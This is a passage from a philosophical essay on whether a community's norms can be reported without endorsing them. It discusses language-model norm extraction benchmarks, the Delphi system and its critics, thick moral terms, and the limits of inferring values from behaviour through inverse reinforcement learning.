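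Votes are still better evidence of approval than a worker's guess, because members of the community cast them. They are also public, so members can learn what others approve of, which partly meets the condition of mutual knowledge in Brennan and his co-authors' account. But members may upvote a comment only because it is funny or because they share its opinion, which shows a personal attitude rather than a view about what anyone ought to do. The method also measures only the dimensions its users choose in advance, so it could show that members of the county's message board prefer polite replies but would miss their objection to filming burials.

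Researchers who infer norms from votes still sometimes rely on people to interpret the votes. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three coders studied 50 posts from five online health communities, choosing posts whose comments had the most varied scores. Each coder worked out why some comments scored well and others badly, and the three then agreed on a list of implicit norms.

### What newer systems can and cannot do

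Current models are much better at supplying norms that somebody has already written down. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that pairs everyday requests with the cultural norms a good answer should reflect. A generator model reads each question and lists the relevant norms, and a small model then answers the question using the list. They scored the answers on coverage, the percentage of answers that make at least one claim matching the benchmark's norms, and faithfulness, the average percentage of an answer's norm claims that match.

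| Source of the norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the small model answers alone) | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained for the task | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |
| NormCraft (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | 76.8 | 53.2 |

Zhang and colleagues trained their generator on only 1,290 examples built from 610 norms. Another model wrote up to three scenarios for each norm: one where nobody has acted yet, one where someone follows the norm, and one where someone breaks it. The generator had to produce the same norm from each scenario. This addresses a weakness of programs that treat whatever people do as the norm. Such a program would conclude from Dan's video that the county approves of filming burials.

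An answer that contains many claims is more likely to score well on coverage, because one match is enough. An answer with one match among four claims gets full credit for coverage but only 25 per cent for faithfulness. A claim that doesn't match may still be true, because no benchmark lists every norm. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score the answers and had two people score a sample covering 50 questions. The trained generator outscored an untrained one given three examples on the full set, but came out slightly behind in the human-scored sample (73 against 75 for coverage). Gaps of a few points between the better systems therefore mean little, though the gain from having a generator at all is large.

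Programs can also reproduce decisions that a community's officials have made. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) presents PAT, a model that learns from moderators' decisions on Reddit and shows readers its criteria. It performs about as well as ChatGPT and earlier moderation models that reveal no criteria. Removing a comment is clearly a sanction, so moderators' decisions fit Hart's account better than votes do. However, moderators are few, and members sometimes complain about their decisions.

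Models do far worse when nobody has written the norm down. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer run by a small language model into a group of AI agents debating exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and answered anyone who broke it with "No response." Wynn and colleagues invented arbitrary rules so that no model could know them from training. A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rule, even when a frontier model generated its replies. It did better with an added component that inferred norms and edited its messages, but results varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

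In their most telling experiment, the group had some harmless habits alongside its rule. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, and the habits were using a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component inferred that every message must contain all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the rule, the more of the irrelevant habits it copied, and penalties for copying them didn't stop this. Attending to sanctions helped somewhat. Every definition in the previous section requires an investigator to separate norms from regularities, and the models failed to do so. Feng and colleagues risked the same mistake when they counted shared templates on MoltBook as norms.

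This was a hard test, because a newcomer can learn from silence only that something went wrong. Mel told Dan exactly what he had done, but text often contains no such explanation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews fifteen years of norm-mining research and describes how hard it is to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces. When everyone complies, there are no violations to observe. If nobody in the county had ever filmed a burial, the message board might contain no trace of one of the residents' strongest convictions. Existing methods look for other signs, such as the absence of an expected action or words like "must not" in documents.

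In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents learned an unfamiliar community's norms only from their own violations. They learned nothing from seeing other agents break or follow the norms. This weakness matters even more for extracting norms from text, because a program that reads a message board sees only other people's behavior and has no violations of its own to learn from. However, stating a thread's norms is a different task from acting in a community, and a model might do better when a prompt directs it to look for norms. *LoSoNA* (2026) provides a way to check this by testing each model on the same group chat with four prompts, ranging from no hint to an explicit statement that the chat may contain a local norm.

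### What "correct" means

NormSage's correctness score of 4.6 is impressive only if "correct" means that the community in question holds the norm. Fung and colleagues asked raters whether, to the best of their knowledge, people agree that the norm holds true. Read literally, this is a question about a social fact, so a rater who hates queueing should still give "One must queue for the bus" a 5 if she believes that nearly everyone else accepts it.

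Raters who learned the task from the examples in the same guidelines, however, may have been scoring whether a norm was sensible. In the examples, somebody proposes dividing up a project by expertise. The guidelines list as a correct norm that assigning tasks by expertise leads to better outcomes, and as an incorrect one that assigning them by the alphabetical order of surnames does. Both are claims about good management, so a rater can reject the second without knowing anything about any community. Yet an office where everybody assigned tasks alphabetically, and protested when a manager didn't, would have that norm even if its projects went badly.

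GPT-3's own check has the same ambiguity. The prompt's "correct/acceptable" could refer to whether a community holds a norm or to whether the norm is acceptable. Child marriage, one of Bicchieri's examples, is a norm in some communities, but a model that answered the question about acceptability would say no, and the program would delete the norm. Over thousands of candidates, such deletions would make communities look more agreeable than they are. Fung and colleagues didn't measure how often they happen. Each one relies on the kind of moral judgment that, on the descriptive view, the program doesn't need. But the prompt could easily be fixed by asking whether most members of the named community think people should follow the rule. Premise (4) concerns only choices that analysts cannot avoid, so a badly worded prompt doesn't refute it.

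Social Chemistry worded its question better, asking what portion of people probably agree with a rule, but its instructions made the answers ambiguous. When recording the judgment in a rule, workers had to copy the original writer's view even if they disagreed with it, and they could show their disagreement by choosing a lower figure for anticipated agreement. A low figure can therefore mean that few people accept the rule or that the worker doesn't. When 50 workers labelled each of 400 rules, women and people in cities tended to give higher estimates for the same rule. The differences were small, but they shouldn't exist if everyone was accurately estimating the same quantity. The workers' own opinions may have influenced their estimates, or they may have been thinking of the people they knew.

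Ratings also depend on how strict the raters are. Pham and colleagues had workers from each culture rate 200 of that culture's norms. The British norms scored 3.16 for correctness, while those of the other five cultures scored between 3.84 and 4.05. Pham and colleagues conclude that the British norms need significant improvement. But the British raters also gave by far the lowest scores for well-formedness (how a norm is worded), even though the same prompts had produced the norms for all six cultures. ChatGPT may have written worse sentences about Britain, but it seems at least as likely that the British raters were stricter. Having the same people rate norms from two cultures they know would help separate these explanations.

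Fung and colleagues used a test of this kind, and its results depend less on whether raters approve of the norms than the correctness scores do. They took pairs of conflicting norms from two cultures, removed the cultures' names, and asked people familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. The raters were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Approving of a norm doesn't help anyone match it to a culture, but a stereotype might, since people can recognise what others commonly say about a group even if it is false.

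Another solution is to test programs on communities whose norms the experimenters have planted. Wynn and colleagues did this, and *SCENE* (2026) does it with more lifelike material, placing a model in a simulated group chat whose other members follow a hidden norm. In one such group, friends might respond to bad news with jokes instead of sympathy. A program is correct if it reports this norm rather than a norm of sympathy, regardless of what anyone thinks of the jokes. However, a program that succeeds in a scripted chat may still fail with real people, who disagree and change their minds.

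The obvious way to check a norm extracted from a real community is to ask its members, but their answers about other people show what they believe about those people. Most raters from the town with the bus queue would overestimate their neighbours' support for its norm, so they would score it as correct. They would be right by Bicchieri's definition, but the score would badly misrepresent what residents personally think. The 17 residents who confirmed the finding about filming burials could be making the same mistake about their neighbours. To find out, an investigator would have to ask each of them separately whether they personally think filming burials is wrong.

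## Reporting a value without endorsing it

According to premise (2), a person can report a community's norms without making a moral evaluation. The simplest argument for this is grammatical. The truth of any report about people's beliefs, including the sentence on the judge's screen, depends only on what those people believe. An astronomer can write "Ptolemy thought that the sun goes round the earth" in a textbook without misleading anyone about the sun.

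Anthropologists routinely report values without endorsing them. In his 1937 book on the Azande of central Africa, E. E. Evans-Pritchard explained which magic they considered a legitimate way to avenge a death and which they condemned as sorcery. He didn't believe that either kind worked. While he lived among them, he even ran his household by their poison oracle, which answers a question by whether a chicken survives a dose of poison. He remarked that this was as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew. Readers can learn from his book what the Azande condemned without learning his own moral views.

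### Speaking from someone else's point of view

A norm report names the people whose opinion it describes, but in conversation speakers often leave that part out. Joseph Raz, one of the exclusive positivists mentioned earlier, gives the example of a meat-eater at a dinner party who tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater sees no reason for anyone to avoid meat and is only telling his friend what a vegetarian ought to do. Raz calls this a detached statement, one made from a point of view the speaker need not share. Lawyers routinely make such statements. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen remarked that even an anarchist could be a professor of law, and Raz's idea explains how. She can tell her students what people legally ought to do while believing that nobody has a duty to obey the law.

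A detached statement differs from a report of what people believe. In another of Raz's examples, an Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in rabbinical law what he should do. The friend's answer can be correct even on a point so obscure that nobody has an opinion about it. Similarly, "You shouldn't post that video", said from the county's point of view, is correct if the county's norms imply it, whether or not any resident has thought about such videos. A survey can establish what residents think, but somebody has to interpret the norms to work out what those norms imply.

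Detached statements also depend on the listener knowing whose point of view the speaker has adopted. The vegetarian knows that his friend eats meat. If his friend gave the same warning to a stranger at the buffet, the stranger would reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the dish.

### The objection from thick terms

Residents who dislike the graveside video would probably call it "disrespectful", which is a thick term, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of "rude" in *Examining Evaluativity in Legal Discourse*. The word expresses disapproval and also describes someone as having caused offence by breaking the rules of good manners. Thin terms such as "good" and "bad" express only approval or disapproval.

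Thick terms can make a report awkward to word. Suppose some villagers think a dress is lewd, and a visitor sees nothing wrong with showing any amount of skin. If she writes that the dress is lewd, she endorses their disapproval. But writing that it *isn't* lewd doesn't help much, because it suggests that some other dress might be, as the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen discusses in The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty (2013). She can solve the problem by using quotation marks and writing that the villagers call the dress "lewd" and disapprove of whatever they call by that name. R. M. Hare's The Language of Morals (1952) describes this "inverted commas" use of value words, in which a speaker alludes to other people's evaluations without making one.

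Quotation marks don't tell the visitor's readers which other dresses the villagers would call lewd, however. The strongest objection to premise (2) starts from this gap:

- (a) Communities state many of their norms in thick terms.
- (b) To report such a norm, an investigator must know which acts the term covers, including acts that nobody has discussed yet.
- (c) What these acts have in common is not visible to someone who ignores the community's evaluative outlook.
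- (d) So the investigator must grasp the evaluative point of the term.
- (e) Grasping the point of an evaluation involves making it.

If all of this is right, nobody can report such a norm without evaluating.

Claim (a) is plausible, although some norms, such as driving on the right, need no thick terms. Whether claim (b) holds depends on how general the report is. If the judge asks only whether residents object to strangers filming at a graveside, a survey can describe the act in neutral words, and nobody has to know what else residents find disrespectful. She needs to know more to report that the county has a norm against "disrespectful" behaviour at funerals.

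The philosopher John McDowell argued for something like (c) in his 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He attacked the theory that a value word consists of a neutral description with an attitude attached. If that were so, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict how the community would use the word in new cases, without considering why anyone cared. McDowell doubted that this was always possible.

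The funeral example shows why. Residents would probably object to the stranger's video, but not to a cousin who streams the service to a grandmother abroad, or to a news crew at a president's burial. They would also object to a guest who doesn't film but follows a football match on his phone. A rule against filming would allow what the guest does, and a rule requiring the family's permission would wrongly exclude the news crew if nobody asked the family. Each change to the rules leads to another exception. Someone who sees what residents care about can predict their verdicts more easily. They may care that nobody treats other people's grief as entertainment or ignores it.

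The objection fails at (e), which McDowell did not accept. He thought someone could easily predict how a community would use a term without sharing its admiration for the things the term applies to. But he doubted that anyone could do so without even trying to make sense of that admiration. Someone can make sense of a concern without having it. For example, a doctor who treats gamblers may understand the attraction of the casino well enough to predict when they will relapse, and still think they should stay away.

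Without (e), the argument shows at most that an investigator has to understand why the community cares. This does not undermine premise (2) when the investigator is an anthropologist. It is less clear whether a program can understand why the community cares, or whether it can produce an accurate report without understanding this.

### Meanings that participants supply

In The Idea of a Social Science (1958), Peter Winch argued that even collecting the facts requires an insider's understanding. He observed that anyone who counts or compares things needs a standard for when two of them are the same. Physicists can set their own standards, but sociologists study people who already have theirs. In the Gospel of Luke, a Pharisee at the temple thanks God that he is not like other men, while a tax collector begs for mercy. An observer might record two prayers, but whether the two men were doing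 the same kind of thing depends on what prayer is, and Winch took that to be a religious question, not a sociological one.

The same difficulty arises with the message board. Dan's apology counted as evidence that he accepted Mel's rule, but on another board "I'm sorry you were upset" might be a recognised insult. A program that counts apologies therefore needs information about what the board's users regard as an apology.

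Winch added that someone who studies a religion needs some religious feeling, as an art historian needs some aesthetic sense. This is the closest he came to (e). But "some religious feeling" can't mean accepting that religion, or nobody could write a history of the Reformation that made sense of both Catholics and Lutherans.

In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), Charles Taylor criticised political scientists who built their theories on data that supposedly needed no interpretation, such as votes and survey answers. They treated a society's values as just attitudes that many individuals happen to have. Taylor replied that some meanings belong to the practices people share. His example is bargaining, which presupposes separate parties who each pursue their own interests and can enter or leave an agreement. He argued that people in a traditional Japanese village that made decisions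 by unanimous consensus had no such practice. Researchers could still ask the villagers whether they approved of bargaining, but the resulting percentages would mislead anyone who assumed that the villagers understood the question as an American would.

Taylor also thought that no neutral procedure can settle a disagreement between two interpreters about what a practice means, and that one of them may have to change as a person before he can understand the other's interpretation. This would make norm reports hard to check. That seems to be more of a problem for premise (3), which is about collecting enough evidence, than for premise (2), because a report that is hard to check can still be free of moral evaluation.

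Researchers could test part of this by giving one group of outsiders only a record of what members did, giving a second group the same record with the members' own explanations, and asking both groups to classify new incidents. If Winch and Taylor are right, the second group should agree with members much more often, and giving the first group more records should not close the gap. Programs that read text have an advantage over the first group because the text includes members' explanations. They lose some of this advantage when researchers choose the categories in advance, as in ValueScope, which scored Reddit comments for formality.

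### Three replies

Bernard Williams, whose Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy (1985) popularized the phrase "thick concept", accepted much of McDowell's argument but rejected (e). He described a sympathetic observer who can follow a community's use of a thick term and anticipate new uses without holding the value behind it. The observer has to grasp the term's evaluative point in imagination rather than treat the term as merely an odd way of sorting neutral features of the world.

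Former believers are evidence for this, since a lapsed Catholic can usually still tell what a devout one would call sacrilege. A critic could answer that the lapsed Catholic learned this while she still believed. Evans-Pritchard is a better example because he had never shared Azande beliefs about magic. A proper test would compare members who hold a value with well-informed outsiders who reject it, using cases that are new to both. On Williams's view, the outsiders could do about as well as the members. If they always did worse, however long they had studied the community, that would be some support for (e).

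Other philosophers defend the theory that McDowell attacked, on which thick terms can be split into a description and an attitude. "Cruel", for instance, might mean "deliberately causes suffering", plus disapproval. But dentists sometimes deliberately cause suffering without being cruel, and adding "without good reason" to exclude them brings evaluation back in. Adding "for pleasure" instead would leave out a jailer who starves his prisoners because he can't be bothered to feed them. Defenders of splitting can reply that no one has a neat definition of "game" either, and that a description may exist even if it is too long or too vague to write down. A neutral description that let people who had never met the community sort new cases as accurately as its members would be strong evidence for their view. Splitting thick terms would make norm reports easier to write, but premise (2) doesn't depend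 on it, because Williams's observer can write them without it.

The statistical reply is that a program can learn the pattern from usage. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the underlying argument in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. This would be very hard to explain if the examples had nothing in common, and a learner can in principle pick up whatever they have in common.

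In 1958, Winch wrote that a firm grasp of how probable each word is in Chinese does not amount to understanding Chinese. Learning such probabilities is close to what language models do, and philosophers still disagree about whether Winch was right. But premise (2) requires only that the report be accurate and free of moral evaluation. Whoever produces it need not understand Chinese, or funerals, in Winch's sense.

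A follower of McDowell could also object that a language model does not work from outside a community's values, because its training text is full of verdicts by people who hold them. This seems correct, so a successful model would not refute (c). It would still show that software can extend a thick term to new cases by relying on other people's evaluations. The most informative test cases are pairs that look alike but differ in what residents care about, such as the stranger's video and the cousin's stream, and pairs that look different but offend for the same reason, such as the video and the football match. A model that had learned only which words occur with "disrespectful" should fail on both kinds.

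### Thick terms in court opinions

If the attitude in a thick term is separable from the description, people should also be able to strengthen or weaken it depending on the setting. Willemsen and colleagues looked for such variation by comparing opinions of the US Courts of Appeals with comments on Reddit. Of the 24 adjectives they chose, six were descriptive, such as "complex". The other 18 were thick terms that were ethical ("honest", "unfair"), epistemic, meaning concerned with knowledge and reasoning ("logical", "inconsistent"), or legal ("lawful", "unjust").

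To measure how evaluatively people use such words, which counting them would not show, Willemsen and colleagues collected phrases in which "and" joins one of the 24 adjectives to another adjective. People usually join adjectives that are both positive or both negative, as in "dishonest and unfair". "Unfair" is probably more evaluative beside "deplorable" than beside "difficult". The researchers found 49,199 of these phrases in the court opinions and 69,211 on Reddit, and looked up the other adjective in each in a dictionary that scores words from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

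| Average score of the partner word | Courts | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Beside negative thick terms | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Beside positive thick terms | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The judges' partner words, whether positive or negative, were thus closer to neutral for ethical, epistemic and legal terms alike. Willemsen and colleagues conclude that legal professionals use thick terms less evaluatively than laypeople. Within the court opinions, ethical terms had the most evaluative partner words, but the three classes differed only slightly.

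Judges' use of stock phrases may also explain the result. The partner words beside positive legal terms were far more repetitive in the court opinions than on Reddit, scoring 1,530 against 133 on a standard measure of repetition. If judges are often reusing stock phrases, the more neutral partner words may reflect legal drafting rather than how much approval a judge expresses by "lawful". The dictionary's scores also mix evaluation with emotion and subjectivity, as Willemsen and colleagues acknowledge. The study is therefore modest evidence that the evaluative force of a thick term varies with its setting. It does not show that judges can remove that force altogether, since their partner words still leaned clearly towards approval or disapproval.

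One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to infer a speaker's attitude from their words. When Judge Edward Cowart sentenced the serial killer Ted Bundy to death, he called the killings "heinous, atrocious, and cruel". Willemsen and colleagues suggest that this arguably displayed contempt for Bundy. But Florida's statute listed "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel" killings among those that could justify a death sentence, and much of the rest of Cowart's statement follows a 1973 definition from the state's supreme court. Cowart may well have despised Bundy, but he would have needed nearly the same words to make the legal finding even if he hadn't.

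### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released Delphi, a system that publicly tested the difference between reporting a value and endorsing it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that Delphi appeared simultaneously as a paper and as a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral judgment, and that people began posting its outputs on social media almost at once. The website eventually received more than four million queries. According to the paper that presents the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), Delphi was purely descriptive, in that it predicted people's moral judgments without prescribing what anyone should do.

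Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 87 per cent came from Social Chemistry, the collection of rules of thumb described earlier, which they reworked into several formats. The rest came mainly from three other collections: short stories with a moral and an immoral ending, everyday scenarios with clear-cut answers, and social media posts labelled for offensiveness. They started with an existing language model of 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained it to give each situation a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase. For "mowing the lawn late at night" the phrase was "it's rude", but adding "if you live in the middle of nowhere" changed it to "it's okay".

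The results gave the statistical reply some support but did not settle the question. Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels for 92.8 per cent of the examples that Jiang and colleagues had held back from training, but these examples came from the same collections as the training data, so they were not very new. A harder test used 259 situations that the team wrote by adding context to simple acts. When the context changed, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change. But Delphi made mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as accepting genocide "if it creates jobs".

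The form of the output matters more for premise (2). Jiang and colleagues call "people think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive. By that distinction, "it's rude" is prescriptive. Leaving out "people think" might not have mattered if everyone who used the website had understood whose opinion they were getting, as Raz's vegetarian does. But the system, which was named after an oracle, gave visitors a verdict without naming the community whose view it was.

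Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, published the most direct criticism a month after the release. They accepted that the data might be useful for describing people's morals, and that a good model might give roughly the same answers as a poll of the people who supplied the data. But they argued that a model that generates moral judgments is unavoidably normative, because a moral judgment is "inherently a prescription" about how things ought to be.

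Talat and colleagues also objected to treating the average answer as the right one. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. Talat and colleagues argued that moral answers can't be checked by measurement in this way, and that the majority can be wrong. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They also complained that Delphi's verdicts belonged to no one, so no one could be held to account for them or argued out of them, whereas a crowd worker can defend or withdraw her own judgment.

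In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country. The survey's staff report moral opinions but would insist that they don't endorse them. Jiang and colleagues said Delphi's outputs could be read the same way. They also said that treating popular opinions as binding would take further arguments, which they did not offer, and that nobody should use the system to make real decisions.

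The comparison with the World Values Survey would be a good defence of Delphi if Delphi had reported its answers the same way. The survey gives its readers a question, a country and a percentage, and "it's rude" contains none of these. Delphi also could not have supplied the percentage from what it had learned. Jiang and colleagues do not list Social Chemistry's guesses about agreement among the fields they used for training. Delphi's evidence supported, at most, a statement like "An American crowd worker would probably call this rude." That is a prediction, and someone who sees nothing wrong with mowing his lawn at midnight can accept it.

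Talat and colleagues were therefore right about the outputs that people saw, but their general claim is too strong. Raz's meat-eater predicts and states what vegetarianism requires without prescribing anything. Nor does Talat and colleagues' argument about averages weaken premise (2). Someone can report a majority's hostility to Roma people and also condemn it, as the UN Women campaigners did with the prejudice in Google's suggestions.

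Jiang and colleagues also overstated their case when they wrote that it is possible to report common moral beliefs without influencing the audience's own. This may be true of some audiences, but on Bicchieri's account such reports can change what conditional followers do. If the judge's county publishes the finding that most residents object to filming mourners, some people may stop filming. Publishing the report can have this effect even though the report contains no evaluation of filming.

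The team's own tests were harder to reconcile with a descriptive aim. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi's answers contradicted the sentence in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often about the poor and the homeless. In a purely descriptive system, such an answer would be an error only if the people whose views it described accepted the right, but this test would penalise a system even for accurately predicting a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the standard was prescriptive and considered it a broadly acceptable minimum. It was a sensible safeguard for a public website, but a test of descriptive accuracy would have compared Delphi's answers with a survey.

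### What later work changed

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of American participants, and the Norm Bank as the work of mainly educated, white crowd workers. It also concedes that the research inevitably involved some value-laden choices. But Delphi's answers in the paper's examples still read "it's rude" and "it's wrong", so only the article attributes these judgments to a particular group.

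The paper also presents two successors that are more openly prescriptive. For Delphi+, the team collected crowd workers' judgments on another 78,131 queries from the website, to reduce the disagreements with human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The team chose the topics with this moral aim, and many of the queries concerned race, gender and other identities. DelphiHybrid goes further by adding ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, such as a rule against killing. It breaks a situation into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child"), gets Delphi's judgment of each part and of several paraphrases, and adds the judgments that the rules imply. It then selects the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions among them. The result is no longer a prediction of anyone's opinion, because the rules can outweigh what the crowd would have said.

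Other projects moved towards description by naming a community, which did not require a new theory of thick terms. The norms in NormSage and the Multi-Cultural Norm Base can be labelled with a culture, and ValueScope measures approval within a particular Reddit community.

Tests of language models have the same ambiguity as NormSage's correctness scores. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. A match could mean that the model predicts people well or that it gives good moral advice, and testers could tell which by asking about each separately.

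## Inferring values from behaviour

According to premise (3), investigators can collect enough evidence of a community's norms. Behaviour looks like a promising source of this evidence, since people may misreport their opinions but a camera records what they do.

Suppose a camera on a motorway with a limit of 65 miles per hour shows most cars doing 75. The footage would look the same in each of three cases. If the drivers accept 75 as a proper speed, the community may have a norm that allows it. If they think it wrong to exceed 65 but do so because they are in a hurry, the community may have a norm against speeding that most people break, like the Moldovans' rule about swimming pools. If they only keep pace with the cars around them and have no view, there may be a regularity but no norm.

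Davis doubts that a program could separate moral convictions from people's other motives, and he sees little use in merely watching behaviour. The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested that a robot caring for a retired man could work out what he values from his activities. Davis objects that the man may be a liar and a thief. The robot would then presumably learn to help him lie and steal, even if he admits that both are wrong.

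### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The program then learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy that someone already follows and looks for the reward function that explains it.

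*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully. Learning a reward function can be more useful than imitating the policy because a reward function is often shorter and carries over better to new settings. For example, a program that has learned how a driver weighs time against danger can work out how fast to drive on a new road, while a program that has only copied his speed on one road may not be able to.

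To work backwards, the program needs an assumption about how people get from rewards to actions. A common one is that they are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make a mistake less often the more it would cost them. For a driver choosing between two speeds, this gives

P(75) / P(65) = exp(β × [R(75) − R(65)])

where P is the probability of choosing a speed, R is its reward, and β measures how reliably he picks the better option. If he does 75 on 88 per cent of his trips and β is 1, the reward for 75 exceeds the reward for 65 by about 2.

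The formula works if the driver's mistakes are random. But people also err systematically, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If the driver favours 65 but gives in to haste every morning, the formula treats each lapse as further evidence that he favours 75.

### Why any values fit

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program can't avoid this mistake by using behaviour alone to learn both what people want and how rational they are. They represent a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the person's habits, biases and weaknesses. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the investigator already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't arisen, so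 further observation can't help.

Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. Less artificial planners can also produce π. The table shows four planner-reward pairs for a driver who is late for work on a road where everyone else is driving at 75.

| His view of the speeds | R(65) | R(75) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
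| Accepts 75 as proper | −1 | +1 | Chooses the speed he values more |
| Thinks 75 is wrong | +1 | −1 | Chooses the faster speed when late, whatever he values |
| Has no view | 0 | 0 | Matches the cars around him |
| Thinks 75 is wrong | +1 | −1 | Chooses the speed he values less |

All four pairs lead the driver to do 75, although the rewards in the top row are the exact opposite of those in the second and last rows. The last pair is psychologically absurd, but his driving doesn't rule it out.

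Watching him on other days would rule out some of these pairs without revealing his values. Suppose he drives at 65 when he has time to spare. This fits the story about haste, but he may instead think that 75 is proper for people who are late and 65 for everyone else. Or he may think 75 is always proper and dawdle when he has time. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a similar ambiguity about food. Someone who eats only when hungry may have a preference for eating that comes and goes, or a constant preference for eating when hungry.

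### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given a program for the policy π, three trivial pairs take hardly any extra code:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs π.
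- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does what he wants most.
- The person wants only to avoid whatever π prescribes, and does what he wants least.

A realistic pair seems likely to be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the pair would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A critic could reply that a person's real values and weaknesses may be the shortest description of his behaviour, since they produced it. The trivial pairs, which need a program for π, would then be slightly longer than the true one.

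This reply works less well against opposite values. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour and is about as long as the original. A strict rule would still choose the shorter pair, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the shorter pair is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

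A program can still predict that the driver will do 75 tomorrow. The result implies that behaviour reveals values only when combined with an assumption about when people act on them. Armstrong denies that this means nobody can know what anyone wants.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an investigator thinks a driver is equally likely to favour 65 or 75, and then sees him doing 75 when he is late. Suppose also that everyone who favours 75 does 75. If 10 per cent of those who favour 65 also do 75 when late, the probability that this driver favours 75 is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. If 80 per cent do, it is only 56 per cent. The investigator can't tell from the footage which figure to assume.

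### Whether the missing assumptions are moral

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that claims about what is do not entail claims about what ought to be. If the assumptions were moral, any finding based on conduct would involve a moral choice, contrary to premise (4).

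The comparison with Hume is misleading here. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the reward function as what ought to be, which makes sense if a machine is meant to serve the person whose rewards it infers. But what a driver values is also a fact about him. "Most drivers who favour 65 give in when they are late" is a psychological claim that speeders and their critics can both accept. Researchers could test it by asking drivers their views in confidence and then recording their speeds.

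Economists have had a similar dispute about revealed preference theory, which derives people's preferences from their choices. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends his view that the theory is "completely untenable". He also maintains that rational choice theory restates the everyday psychology people use to explain one another, so on his view the assumptions that connect values to choices are ordinary psychological ones.

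Some of the assumptions involve evaluation, though not moral evaluation. *Anchoring vs taste* imagines an agent who values a bar of chocolate at £1 or £3 depending on a film, and another case where the price depends on whether the bar contains nuts. The two patterns look alike, so the post needs an explicit assumption to call the film's influence a bias and the liking for nuts a preference. The assumption is roughly that an influence is a bias if it changes the answer without being part of the question the agent is considering. People may disagree about where to draw this line. *Three anchorings* gives the example of paying less for the same chocolate when the seller is rude, which could be a mistake about the chocolate or a reasonable response to the seller.

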